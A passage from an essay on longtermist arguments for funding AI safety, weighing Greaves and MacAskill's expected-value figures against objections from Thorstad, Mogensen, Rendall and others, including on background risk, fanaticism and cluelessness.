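Greaves and MacAskill begin their calculation for AI with the chance that it causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century, which they put at 0.1 per cent or more. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The fall in risk is therefore

0.1% × 1% = 0.001%

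or one in 100,000. A billion dollars is ten million lots of $100, so each $100 cuts the risk by one in a trillion. Multiplying by the expected number of future lives gives the equivalent of a trillion lives saved per $100 on the main estimate, a million on the low estimate and 100 on the restricted one.

They made similar estimates for two other dangers, detecting the remaining large asteroids and strengthening health systems against pandemics. Here is what $100 buys in each case, measured in future lives:

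| $100 spent on | Main estimate (10²⁴) | Low estimate (10¹⁸) | Restricted estimate (10¹⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, bednets save more lives (0.025) than asteroid detection and slightly more than pandemic preparedness, but AI safety saves 4,000 times as many as bednets. Someone who doubts that humanity will ever leave Earth would therefore have to base her longtermism on AI, and the AI calculation has the least evidence of the three.

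The asteroid figures come partly from NASA's Spaceguard survey, which cost $71 million and had tracked over 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide by 2012. But the chance that an impact would kill everyone is an assumption. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" about how much good AI safety work does per dollar.

Their figure of 0.1 per cent has some support. The median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers was 5 per cent, fifty times as high, and even the tournament superforecasters' figure was 0.38 per cent. These are opinions, and at least one of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a far lower figure. Still, anyone who puts the risk below 0.1 per cent disagrees with most of the people who have tried to estimate it.

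The claim that $1 billion would prevent 1 per cent of catastrophes is a guess. When Greaves and MacAskill made it, Open Philanthropy was the only major foundation focused on these risks, and it was spending less than $30 million a year. If 80,000 Hours' upper estimate is right, the field now spends $1 billion a year. Nobody knows whether a year of this work has removed 1 per cent of the danger, and the next billion will probably achieve less than the first.

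The guess could be much too high without changing the result. On the restricted estimate and with a 0.1 per cent risk, AI safety saves as many lives per dollar as bednets if $1 billion prevents one in 400,000 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The argument fails only if the inputs are all very low. In an example from Greaves and MacAskill, there are 10¹⁴ future people, the risk is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that risk, which yields 0.001 lives saved per $100. They call this combination unreasonable but admit that this is contentious.

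Nearly all of this margin comes from future people. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, the same cautious inputs imply that $100 spent on AI safety would save 0.008 lives, about a third as many as spending it on bednets. The future is so large that evidence about the other inputs matters less, which makes the conclusion hard to overturn. On the main estimate, the work could be ten billion times less effective than Greaves and MacAskill suppose and still beat bednets. But the work has to reduce the risk on balance. If safety research did slightly more to speed up dangerous AI than to make it safe, the same huge number would multiply the harm. Greaves and MacAskill think it too pessimistic to suppose that the research is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They name cluelessness and fanaticism, along with the cost-effectiveness figures, as the weakest points in their case.

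Greaves and colleagues have another answer for readers who doubt that any current project would help. Society could pay for research into what would help, or invest the money until a good opportunity comes along. Strong longtermism therefore fails on tractability only if nothing we could do now or discover later would make a difference. As an example of long-term investment, Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, and by 1990 the two funds had grown to almost $5 million and $2.3 million. Greaves and colleagues mention the period before advanced AI spreads widely as a good time for such a fund to pay out.

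Greaves and MacAskill apply the argument to individuals by imagining a graduate, Adam, who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They say he would do more good in expectation in AI safety. The former doctor faced a similar choice. On their figures, a $10,000 donation lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion, so it will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens.

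### From "best" to "ought"

The argument so far is about which actions are best. Many moral theories deny that we must always do what is best, so Greaves and MacAskill need a further step to show that we ought to prioritize the far future. They call this claim deontic strong longtermism.

Greaves and colleagues explain the step with a variation on Singer's pond. A child asks a passer-by to wade in and fetch her football. Her joy might outweigh his annoyance at wet clothes, so wading in may be the best thing to do, but he does nothing wrong if he walks on. If the child is drowning, he must wade in, because the sacrifice is the same but the stakes are much higher. They conclude that we are required to do something when it would do vastly more good than the alternatives, involves comparatively little sacrifice and breaks no serious moral rule.

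The principle is close to the weaker of Singer's two. It leaves room for absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on torture, and for a parent's right to save her own child first. Nor would it justify atrocities for the sake of the future. Greaves and MacAskill discuss the French Revolution and argue that France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror. But they think the principle plainly covers someone who has already decided to give away $1,000 and is choosing a charity. If the far-future option is thousands of times better and costs her the same, she ought to choose it.

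The main reply is Mogensen's *Staking Our Future*, which rejects the principle by appealing to the non-identity problem. Suppose our work on AI safety changes who or what governs the world in 2300. It will also change where people live and whom they meet, and so which children are born. A woman who leads a poor but bearable life under a hostile AI in 2300 would never have existed if we had done better, so she can't complain that we made her worse off. If our duties to help people depend on such complaints, the better future may be best even though we don't owe it to anybody. *Staking Our Future* concludes that there are plausible grounds for denying that any sound argument leads from "best" to "ought" for the kinds of improvement Greaves and MacAskill emphasise.

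Karri Heikkinen also objects to the stakes principle, but for a different reason. On some moral theories, many tiny benefits can't add up to outweigh one person's life. By the paper's figures, giving $4,000 to AI safety improves each future person's prospects by one chance in 25 billion. On these theories, even 10²⁴ such improvements might not justify giving the money to AI safety instead of using it to save one child's life.

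Greaves and MacAskill reply that both objections would also rule out duties that people clearly have. Most of the damage from climate change will fall on people who are not yet born, and any climate policy will change who those people are, but governments plainly ought to act. A soldier in the Second World War or a voter in a general election also makes only a tiny difference to each person who benefits, but sometimes has a duty to act. They concede in a footnote that none of these people is passing up a chance to save many identified lives, which is the case where Heikkinen's objection is strongest.

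The climate example shows that we can have duties concerning people whose identities depend on what we do. But the argument also requires those duties to keep growing with the number of people until they override everything else, and the example doesn't show that. *In Defense of Stakes-Sensitivity* avoids this dispute by arguing that good people want to act well, and that they can have decisive reasons to do what is best even if nobody calls it a duty. This will satisfy someone like the former doctor, who was already looking for the best use of her career, more than someone who wants to know what morality can demand of her.

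Even if we grant the duty, it may not extend very far. Greaves and MacAskill claim only that the world now spends too little on the far future, and they are unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if a tenth of the world's income already went to the best projects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. Greaves and Tarsney leave open whether the more expansive form is plausible.

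### Survival or a better future

Bostrom's 2013 paper suggested a rule of thumb that he called "maxipok": maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Longtermists have since begun to argue about how good "OK" would be. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of a series from the research organisation Forethought, calls the avoidance of near-term catastrophe "Surviving" and the quality of the future that survivors get "Flourishing". MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, multiply the two:

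expected value of the future = S × F

S is the probability that we survive, and F is the expected value of the future if we do, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

MacAskill thinks that S is above 80 per cent and F below 10 per cent. If S is exactly 80 per cent and F exactly 10 per cent, the future is worth 0.08. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. If we left the risks unchanged but made sure that survivors got the best feasible future, it would be worth 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

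These gains measure only the scale of each problem. Nobody can solve either one completely, and MacAskill says that tractability is the strongest argument against his view, which is why he puts the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark". The result also depends on how good the best possible future would be. He believes that a world like ours without its worst faults, and with plenty of everything we now want, might still be only slightly better than today's when measured against what is possible. Someone who thinks such a world would be 90 per cent as good as any could be would put survival first, because with S still at 80 per cent, complete safety adds 0.18 and perfection only 0.08.

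Longtermists' priorities seem to have moved in MacAskill's direction. In *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, Hutchinson (2026) says that a decade ago longtermists very often worked on dangers that could kill everyone, and that many now worry more about a few people using AI to seize power. She attributes this shift partly to changes in the world. Current AI systems understand what people want better than many researchers expected, so alignment looks more promising. Progress has been slow enough for ambitious people to plan how to exploit it, but perhaps too fast for governments to respond. The United States government has also opposed safety laws and shown less respect for the separation of powers.

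She suspects that other reasons have more to do with fashion. The public finds tyranny easier to believe in than extinction, which gives campaigners an incentive to talk about tyranny. She also still has "a strong intuition" that the effects of almost everything we do fade over long periods. Immortal digital rulers might be an exception, but new technology has often upset the balance of power, and advanced AI will bring a great deal of it.

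In reply to Hutchinson, MacAskill estimated the chance of an event by 2100 that prevents Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars at under 1 per cent, and the chance of one that significantly changes the long-term value of civilisation at over 50 per cent. He thinks that if AI takes power from humanity, our species will probably survive, because keeping some people alive would take almost none of the AI's resources, and that the AI would then settle space itself. Tristan Katz objected that there are compelling arguments that extinction is the most likely result.

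MacAskill added that if a pandemic killed everyone, another species capable of technology would probably evolve before the Earth became uninhabitable. This weakens the clearest example of a persistent state in his paper with Greaves, because the absence of any civilisation might not be permanent even though human extinction would be. Bostrom had considered this possibility in 2013 and thought it far from certain. He also doubted that the new species would necessarily have the qualities we value.

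Ben Millwood, also debating Hutchinson's post, argued that preventing extinction has an enormous long-term effect only if the risk is high now and later becomes very low. Otherwise we only postpone extinction. People who expect the risk to fall usually rely on space settlement, because a disaster on one planet could not then kill everyone. But if settlement protects the human race for ever, it might also protect its institutions and ideas, including bad ones. Vasco Grilo questioned whether permanence is enough in either case. The European Union's ban on battery cages for hens could last for ever, but if campaigners only brought it forward by three to ten years, they did good only for those years.

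The practical dispute is mainly about which AI work to do. In February 2026 MacAskill asked 16 people at the Existential Security Summit to rank causes for a talented newcomer to work on. They put AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. He noted that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. He also estimated that AI safety still receives ten to a hundred times as much money and labour from the community as concentration of power.

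Work on Flourishing may depend more on longtermism than work on Surviving does. The forum post *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* suggests that efforts to improve the value of the far future probably need longtermism as a premise. A parent has good reason to want her children to survive the arrival of advanced AI, but she may not care whether civilisation in a million years is 10 per cent or 12.5 per cent as good as it could be. MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

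## Objections to the calculation

Someone can agree that we should do as much good as possible, and that future people count as much as we do, and still think longtermists have miscalculated. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) describes three errors that he thinks make reducing existential risk look far more valuable than it is. He grants something close to total utilitarianism throughout, so that his argument could persuade people who accept it.

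### Three corrections

Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. The risk he had in mind was the risk that humanity fails to last another billion years, or ten million centuries. If each century carries a risk r, the chance of surviving N centuries is

(1 − r)ᴺ

With N at ten million, this chance reaches 10⁻⁸ only if r is 1.8 in a million or lower. (*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023), the working paper that preceded the article, gives 1.6, but the formula gives 1.84.) Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six, about 90,000 times higher. A change in risk that looks tiny over a billion years therefore requires an enormous change in every century, and we have little control over most of those centuries.

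We have more influence over the risk in our own century than in later ones. Suppose every century carries a risk of about 20 per cent, and we reduce this century's risk by 10⁻⁸. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about five centuries, counting this one. At Bostrom's figure of a billion lives a century, the expected benefit of the reduction is 10⁻⁸ × 5 billion, or 50 lives.

Keeping risk low for so long would also take cooperation between generations that never meet. If the target is one in a million per century, a single generation that runs a one-in-ten risk uses up the allowance of a hundred thousand others.

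Thorstad also objects to treating one danger as if it were the only one. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1 per cent. They assumed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years, and one of their models put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health charities is about $100. He recalculated the cost on the assumption that other things could kill us too:

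| Effect of the spending | Total risk of 1% a century | Total risk of 20% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts biological risk by 1% in every century | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 |
| Cuts it by 1% in this century only | $1,800–5,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

The same problem affects the case for working on AI safety. Ord puts the total existential risk over the next century at one in six and the risk from unaligned AI at one in ten, which leaves nearly 7 per cent for everything else. If we solved alignment permanently but the other risks recurred every century, humanity could expect to last only about fourteen more centuries. Greaves and MacAskill assume ten thousand centuries in their most cautious estimate.

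The third correction lowers the number of future people. Estimates of the future population are usually based on how many people a planet or galaxy could support, while demographers consider how many children people are likely to have. Worldwide, women had more than five children each on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3. In 2022 the figure was 1.8 in the United States and 1.1 in South Korea. Demographers are fairly confident that the world's population will peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then shrink. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe.

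If we put 30 billion future people into Greaves and MacAskill's calculation for AI, $100 saves 0.03 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. Their restricted estimate gave 100 lives. If we also raise their 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe to the 5 per cent found in surveys, the figure for 30 billion people rises to 1.5 lives. AI safety then saves 60 times as many lives as bednets, rather than trillions of times as many.

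Nobody can forecast birth rates for thousands of years, and a small group that kept having large families would eventually outnumber everyone else. Thorstad replies that fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest, and that children often don't share their parents' wish for a big family. Fertility treatment and washing machines haven't reversed the decline either. He accepts that optimists may be right to expect some growth, but filling the galaxy would take far more.

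Even rapid settlement of space may be too slow to make preventing extinction the better use of money. Christian Tarsney modelled a civilisation that spreads in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, spending on preventing extinction does more good than spending on global health if the risk of extinction stays below about 1.3 per cent a century. Thorstad kept the rest of the model but gave settlers a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, which lowered the threshold to about 0.15 per cent.

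Digital minds are the exception to this, because their makers could program them to multiply. Thorstad points out that if nearly all of the expected value lies in digital populations, longtermists may have to put the safety of those populations ahead of the welfare of future humans, and he leaves readers to judge that implication.

### Why the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, turns the point about background risk into a general result, using a model of Ord's. Every century of human life has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. Humanity gets through the first century with probability 1 − r, through the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

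v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20 per cent this comes to 4v, and at 0.1 per cent it comes to 999v.

Now suppose we remove all of the risk in this century and none of it in later ones. This century becomes certain, and every later term loses one factor of (1 − r):

v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

The gain is the difference between the two:

v/r − v(1 − r)/r = v

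A hundred years of complete safety is worth one extra century, however high the risk r is. A higher risk means more risk to remove but less of a future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Removing a tenth of the risk over those hundred years is worth a tenth of a century.

In this model, a higher existential risk does not strengthen the case for working to reduce it, although people who want more of this work usually try to show that the risk is high. Cutting the risk by a given proportion is worth the same whatever the starting level. Cutting it by one percentage point is worth less when the risk starts higher, falling from half a century at 2 per cent to a twentieth of a century at 20 per cent.

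The result holds under some generous changes to the model. If each century is worth more than the last, so that the hundredth is worth a hundred times as much as the first, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20 per cent. If value grows with the square of time, the same reduction is worth 4.5v. Making the reduction permanent doesn't help much either, since halving a 20 per cent risk in every century is worth 5v. Growth helps much more when the risk is low. At a risk of 0.2 per cent, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth almost 50,000v if value grows with the square of time.

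But v is still a lot of lives. Suppose a world has ten billion lives a century and a constant 20 per cent risk, with AI accounting for ten of the twenty points this century. If Greaves and MacAskill are right that $1 billion removes 1 per cent of the AI risk, it cuts the total risk by a tenth of a percentage point. That is worth 50 million lives, at $20 each, compared with about $4,000 per life for bednets, so AI safety is still 200 times as cost-effective. However, evidence about tractability could easily overturn a lead of that size, unlike the enormous lead on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate. Thorstad himself says that reducing existential risk could be quite valuable, but he denies that its value is astronomical.

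### The time of perils

The result is very different if the risk is going to fall. Suppose this century carries a 20 per cent risk and every later century carries 0.01 per cent. If humanity survives this century, the expected value of its history from now on is 10,000v. It has an 80 per cent chance of surviving, so the future is worth 8,000v today. Removing this century's risk would raise that to 10,000v, a gain of 2,000v instead of v.

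The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through this period. The phrase comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that many civilisations discover how to destroy themselves before they learn how not to. Both halves of the hypothesis matter. Here is what removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth if the risk stays at 20 per cent during the dangerous period:

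| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

*High risk, low reward* explains the right-hand side of the table with an example. If you had a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of this weekend but could expect a long life afterwards, you would do almost anything to improve your odds. If you faced the same daily chance for a year, you would almost certainly die whatever you did, so you would do better to enjoy the time you had.

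Thorstad examines three reasons to expect the risk to fall. One is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser, but neither explains how wisdom could cut the risk a thousandfold. If wisdom meant that countries learned to act as one, India or China would have less than seven times as much reason to care about a global catastrophe as it does now, because each already has more than 15 per cent of the world's people.

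Leopold Aschenbrenner argues on economic grounds that as people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this spending can drive the risk towards zero. Thorstad calls it one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but he notes that the danger in the model comes from consumption, while the risks that worry longtermists most come from new technology. The model also assumes that societies allocate their money optimally, and longtermists complain that they don't.

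Settling other planets would protect us from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in ten thousand per century. A hostile superintelligence that had taken over the Earth could presumably reach Mars too.

### Could AI end the danger?

Thorstad's argument against the time of perils leaves out the reason that matters most to people in AI safety, which is that AI might end the dangerous period. *High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside in a note because the question would take too long to settle. His argument therefore applies only to versions of the hypothesis that don't depend on AI.

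The EA Forum's *Time of perils* entry quotes Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Some of his reasons, such as cheap ways of detecting and killing germs, have little to do with AI, but two depend on it. Aligned AI could block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources, and AI police could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

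*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence gives people more time to work on alignment but also prolongs their exposure to other dangers it could have removed, such as those from synthetic biology. For example, if these other risks add up to 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from AI by more than that. People who think AI poses most of the danger will usually favour delay.

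In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Matthew Rendall (2024) adds that AI is a different kind of risk from nuclear war. He borrows Cotton-Barratt's distinction between risks that last as long as we are exposed to them and risks that come with a transition. The longer countries keep nuclear weapons, the more likely somebody is to use them. Superintelligence would arrive only once, if at all, so a model that repeats the risk every century exaggerates it.

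He also objects to assuming that we know the annual risk of extinction. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, used 0.1 per cent, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks the true risk is at least ten times lower. At 0.01 per cent a year, the chance of surviving that long is 37 per cent. Someone who finds the two rates equally credible should average the chances of survival, not the rates, which gives about 18 per cent. Over long periods, the lower rate accounts for nearly all of this average.

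This is also the main argument of *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (December 2025). If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity could ever reach a state of almost no risk, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else would kill us first, then preventing a catastrophe is worth a hundredth of what longtermists say. That reduction hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people.

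On the earlier figures, removing this century's risk is worth 2,000v if the time of perils is certain. If it has a 5 per cent chance of being true, the lower end of Rendall's estimate, the gain is still about 100v. The time of perils would add less than the value of a single century only if its chance of being true were below one in 2,000. Such confidence that it is false seems hard to justify when it concerns a technology that does not exist yet.

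But it is also hard to see what justifies 5 per cent. When a commenter asked Rendall why he hadn't chosen 0.5 or 50, he answered that it was his subjective judgement and he felt fairly sure 0.5 was too low. In the comments on Thorstad's 2022 forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one reader argued from history instead. Our species has survived for around 300,000 years, he said, so the risk cannot always have been high. If it is high now, it must have risen recently, and a later fall is no stranger than a permanent rise. Another reader objected that risk might instead go up and down, or drift at random. The first conceded that he had overlooked this, but still thought that nobody could dismiss the time of perils without strong evidence for one of the alternatives.

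Thorstad answers that anyone who expects the risk to fall has to explain why. If technology causes the danger and is advancing quickly, the obvious prediction is that the danger will grow. It is reasonable to ask for an explanation, but his argument doesn't rule out the one that AI safety researchers give.

This explanation changes the argument for AI safety. A commenter on the *Contra Thorstad* post observed that longtermists used to say that a dangerous technology threatened a huge future. Now they also have to say that the same technology, in good hands, would permanently remove almost every other danger. People who don't believe in superintelligence will reject this, including some who worry about pandemics or nuclear war. And an AI that could prevent every catastrophe for a million years would need much the same powers as the permanent dictatorship that longtermists are trying to avoid.

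### Fanaticism and Pascal's mugging

Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds would outweigh everything else. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that this assumes fanaticism, which means letting a tiny probability of an enormous payoff outweigh a near-certain large good.

The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky named and Bostrom later wrote up as a dialogue. A stranger asks you for $100 and promises to use magical powers to save 10³⁰ people. You put the chance that he is telling the truth at one in 10²⁰. Paying him would still save ten billion lives in expectation, while spending the $100 on bednets would save 0.025. If you assign a lower probability, he can promise to save more people. Someone who always maximises expected value will give him the money, and most people think this is a mistake.

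One reason to refuse the mugger is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. If a promise of ten times as many lives is at least ten times less likely to be true, the mugger gains nothing by offering larger numbers. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can't be certain the probability falls that fast, and that even a slight doubt is enough for the huge numbers to dominate the calculation again. A commenter answers that larger offers are less credible in ordinary life, and that there is no reason to think the pattern stops at astronomical ones. Another points out a problem with the appeal to infinity. If one act has some chance of producing infinite value, so does every other act, and expected value can no longer rank them.

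One objection is that donating to AI safety resembles Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for money in return for an enormous reward that he is very unlikely to deliver. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $10,000 lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion, so the donor is paying for a tiny chance of making an enormous difference. The evidence for the danger is better than a stranger's word, but the calculation has the same form.

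A government's position is very different. If the risk is 5 per cent and a national programme could remove a fifth of it, the programme would lower the risk by one percentage point. Paying for that does not require fanaticism. The Dutch build sea defences against storms they expect once in ten thousand years.

The size of the future raises the problem of tiny probabilities again, even for a government. A risk of 5 per cent is not tiny, but an estimate of 10²⁴ future lives may depend on a very small chance that humanity settles space. Rendall's estimate of a 5 to 10 per cent chance of lasting survival would remove this worry too, which is why he says that longtermists can manage without tiny probabilities, but someone who puts that chance at one in a billion cannot make the same argument.

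The difference between the donor and the government also complicates the simplest solution, which is to ignore very small probabilities. Some philosophers, including Bradley Monton and Nicholas Smith, think that we may do this. Suppose that everyone ignores any chance below one in a billion. A hundred thousand people with $10,000 each would then all decline to give to AI safety, because each donation would change the odds by only one in ten billion. Together they would have turned down a programme that changed the odds by one in 100,000, which is well above the threshold. The result of applying the rule therefore depends on whether we consider one donor or all of them.

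Other theories that reject fanaticism face a dilemma, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas set out in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. One option is certain to save a thousand people, and a second has a 99 per cent chance of saving a million. The second seems better. A third option, which multiplies the chance by 0.99 again and the number saved by a thousand again, seems better still. After 2,000 such steps, the chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. If every step is an improvement, the last option is better than the first, as fanaticism holds.

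We can avoid this conclusion by denying that every step was an improvement. But then at some point we would refuse to trade a 50 per cent chance of saving some people for a 49.5 per cent chance of saving a thousand times as many, which seems far too timid. The only other way to avoid it is to deny that "better than" is transitive, so that each option is better than the one before but the last is still worse than the first.

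One form of timidity is to cap how much total value counts. The closer the universe already is to the cap, the less a new life adds, so whether we should fund AI safety could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient Egypt. Opponents of fanaticism have to accept something odd, but they may well find it easier to accept than paying the mugger.

### Cluelessness and the race

The objections so far assume that AI safety work reduces risk. But we may be clueless about this work, meaning unable to say whether its long-run effects are good or bad on balance. If so, a larger future only increases the uncertainty.

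In one sense we are clueless about the effects of everything we do. Thorstad's example is a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or the founder's chief opponent. Greaves argues in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness* that such cases don't prevent us from making decisions. The driver has no more reason to expect one accident than the other, so the possibilities cancel out and she can decide based on what she can foresee. Cluelessness is a serious problem when we have good reasons to expect a large benefit and good reasons to expect a large harm, and don't know how to weigh them against each other.

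AI safety may be one of these cases. Suppose the former doctor finds a way to make chatbots follow instructions more reliably. Her method makes them less likely to do things their users don't want, but it also makes them better products. The extra revenue pays for larger models, and rival companies hurry to keep up. Something like this has already happened. Researchers worried about safety did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Companies then used it to turn language models into popular chatbots.

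Defenders of this research say that the companies would have found such methods anyway, because their customers wanted them. That is probably true, but it reduces the research's benefit as well as its harm. If somebody else would have published the doctor's method six months later, she brought both the safer product and the faster race forward by only six months.

An example with invented numbers shows why the question is hard to settle. Suppose her method would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points if it had no effect on the race, but it also brings advanced AI forward by a week. If losing that week of preparation adds 0.001 points of risk, she has done more good than harm, but if it adds 0.05 points, she has done five times as much harm as good. She could use a figure in between, but a slightly different and equally reasonable one might reverse the answer.

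Some philosophers conclude that she should not settle on one figure. They think a reasonable person's beliefs are imprecise when the evidence is this thin, and that we should represent them with a range of probabilities. The value of her research is then also a range, from 0.009 points of risk removed to 0.04 points added.

She still needs a rule for choosing. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen considers a rule that accepts an option unless some alternative is better on every probability in the range. By this rule, the doctor may publish her method or burn it. Mogensen argues that the rule may also undermine many of the rankings effective altruists care about. Saving a child from malaria changes the size of future populations and the growth of economies, and we don't know whether the effects over thousands of years are good. We may therefore be unable to say that bednets are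 a better use of money than a charity most effective altruists would consider wasteful.

A donor who gives up on AI safety because she can't predict its long-run effects has the same problem with bednets, as long as she counts the far future at all. Cluelessness alone is therefore not a reason to move her money back to global health. She could ignore the effects she can't judge and go by the rest, and bednets would then do well. But many people who do this will have stopped being longtermists in practice.

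Longtermists have often hoped that existential risk would be the exception, because we can identify the dangers now and, if the future is likely to be good, preventing extinction is good whatever happens afterwards. Greaves and MacAskill may be right that the field as a whole is more likely to help than to backfire, since the world would hardly seem safer if nobody had studied the problem. But that doesn't tell us whether a particular project will help. Projects also differ in their commercial value. A test that shows whether a model is hiding its abilities is less useful for selling the model than a method that makes it more helpful. A researcher worried about the race can choose the first kind of work, although companies may be slower to adopt work that doesn't help them sell anything.

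Safety research can backfire outside AI too. Ord and others think that developing a system for deflecting asteroids would be a mistake for now, because people could also use it to steer an asteroid towards the Earth.

Thorstad also argues that if longtermists overlooked three important factors in their calculations, they have probably overlooked others, and nobody knows which way those would push the answer. His critics draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. One of Rendall's commenters complained that academic critics of longtermism don't allow enough for the chance that their own models are wrong, and praised Tarsney for considering a range of possible values for the long-run risk. When we average over models, the few in which humanity lasts for millions of years dominate the total, just as Ng's rate dominated Stern's. Deciding whether to trust that average raises the question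 of fanaticism again.

A person who cares only about people alive today can set aside most of these objections, because she doesn't need to know what will happen in a thousand years. She still needs to know whether AI safety work speeds up the race to build advanced AI, since she would be alive to see the result.

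## The case from people alive today

If a couple who could have a happy child decide not to, most people think they have done nothing wrong, because nobody has lost anything. A person-affecting view turns this judgement into the general rule that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone.

People who hold this view disagree with Greaves and MacAskill's decision to multiply a small fall in risk by 10²⁴ future lives. They reason that if humanity dies out, those future people will never exist and so will have lost nothing. They would instead multiply by the number of people the catastrophe would kill.

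The strictest version of the view counts only people who exist now. This has odd results even for ordinary charity. A bednet that arrives in three years may protect a toddler who has not been conceived yet, and the strictest version ignores that benefit. A broader version also counts people who will exist whatever we do. Neither version counts people who will exist only if humanity survives.

Every version of the view has trouble accounting for miserable lives. If a couple know that their child would live for a week in agony, they have a strong reason not to conceive it, although no child will be better off for their decision. A defender of the view has to explain why a possible child's misery counts against creating it, while a possible child's happiness doesn't count in favour of creating it.

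Public opinion on how bad human extinction would be seems to shift easily. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people thought extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

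The present-generation case for AI safety counts only people alive today. Extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, and we can see this without settling philosophical questions about future generations.

### Eight billion lives

If only living people count, Greaves and MacAskill's cautious inputs imply that $100 spent on AI safety saves 0.008 lives, compared with 0.025 for bednets. The AI safety figure is not in their paper, but comes from replacing future people with living ones and keeping their other inputs.

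Their risk of 0.1 per cent was deliberately low. At Ord's 10 per cent, the same $100 saves 0.8 lives, or 32 times as many as bednets. The two break even at a risk of

0.1% × 0.025 / 0.008 ≈ 0.3%

which is slightly below the estimate of the tournament's superforecasters and far below the median in surveys of AI researchers. All of this assumes that $1 billion averts 1 per cent of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen, which is a guess. Here is what happens if the guess is too high:

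| Share of catastrophes that $1 billion averts | Lives saved per $100 at a 10% risk | Compared with bednets | Risk at which the two break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8 | 32 times as many | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.08 | 3 times as many | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.008 | a third as many | 31% |

Someone who counts only people alive today, and who puts the risk at 10 per cent, could overestimate the tractability of AI safety by a factor of 32 and still be right to prefer it to bednets. For a longtermist who uses Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, the margin for error is a factor of almost 40 trillion.

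Two refinements make the comparison less favourable to AI safety. First, some people alive today will die of other causes before any catastrophe. If half of today's population has died by then, the break-even risk doubles to 0.6 per cent. Second, bednets mostly protect young children, who might live for another sixty years, while the average person has about forty left. Counting years of life instead of lives raises the break-even risk further, to about 0.9 per cent. The first refinement matters much less to someone who expects the danger within ten years, because most of today's population would still be alive.

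### What a government should pay

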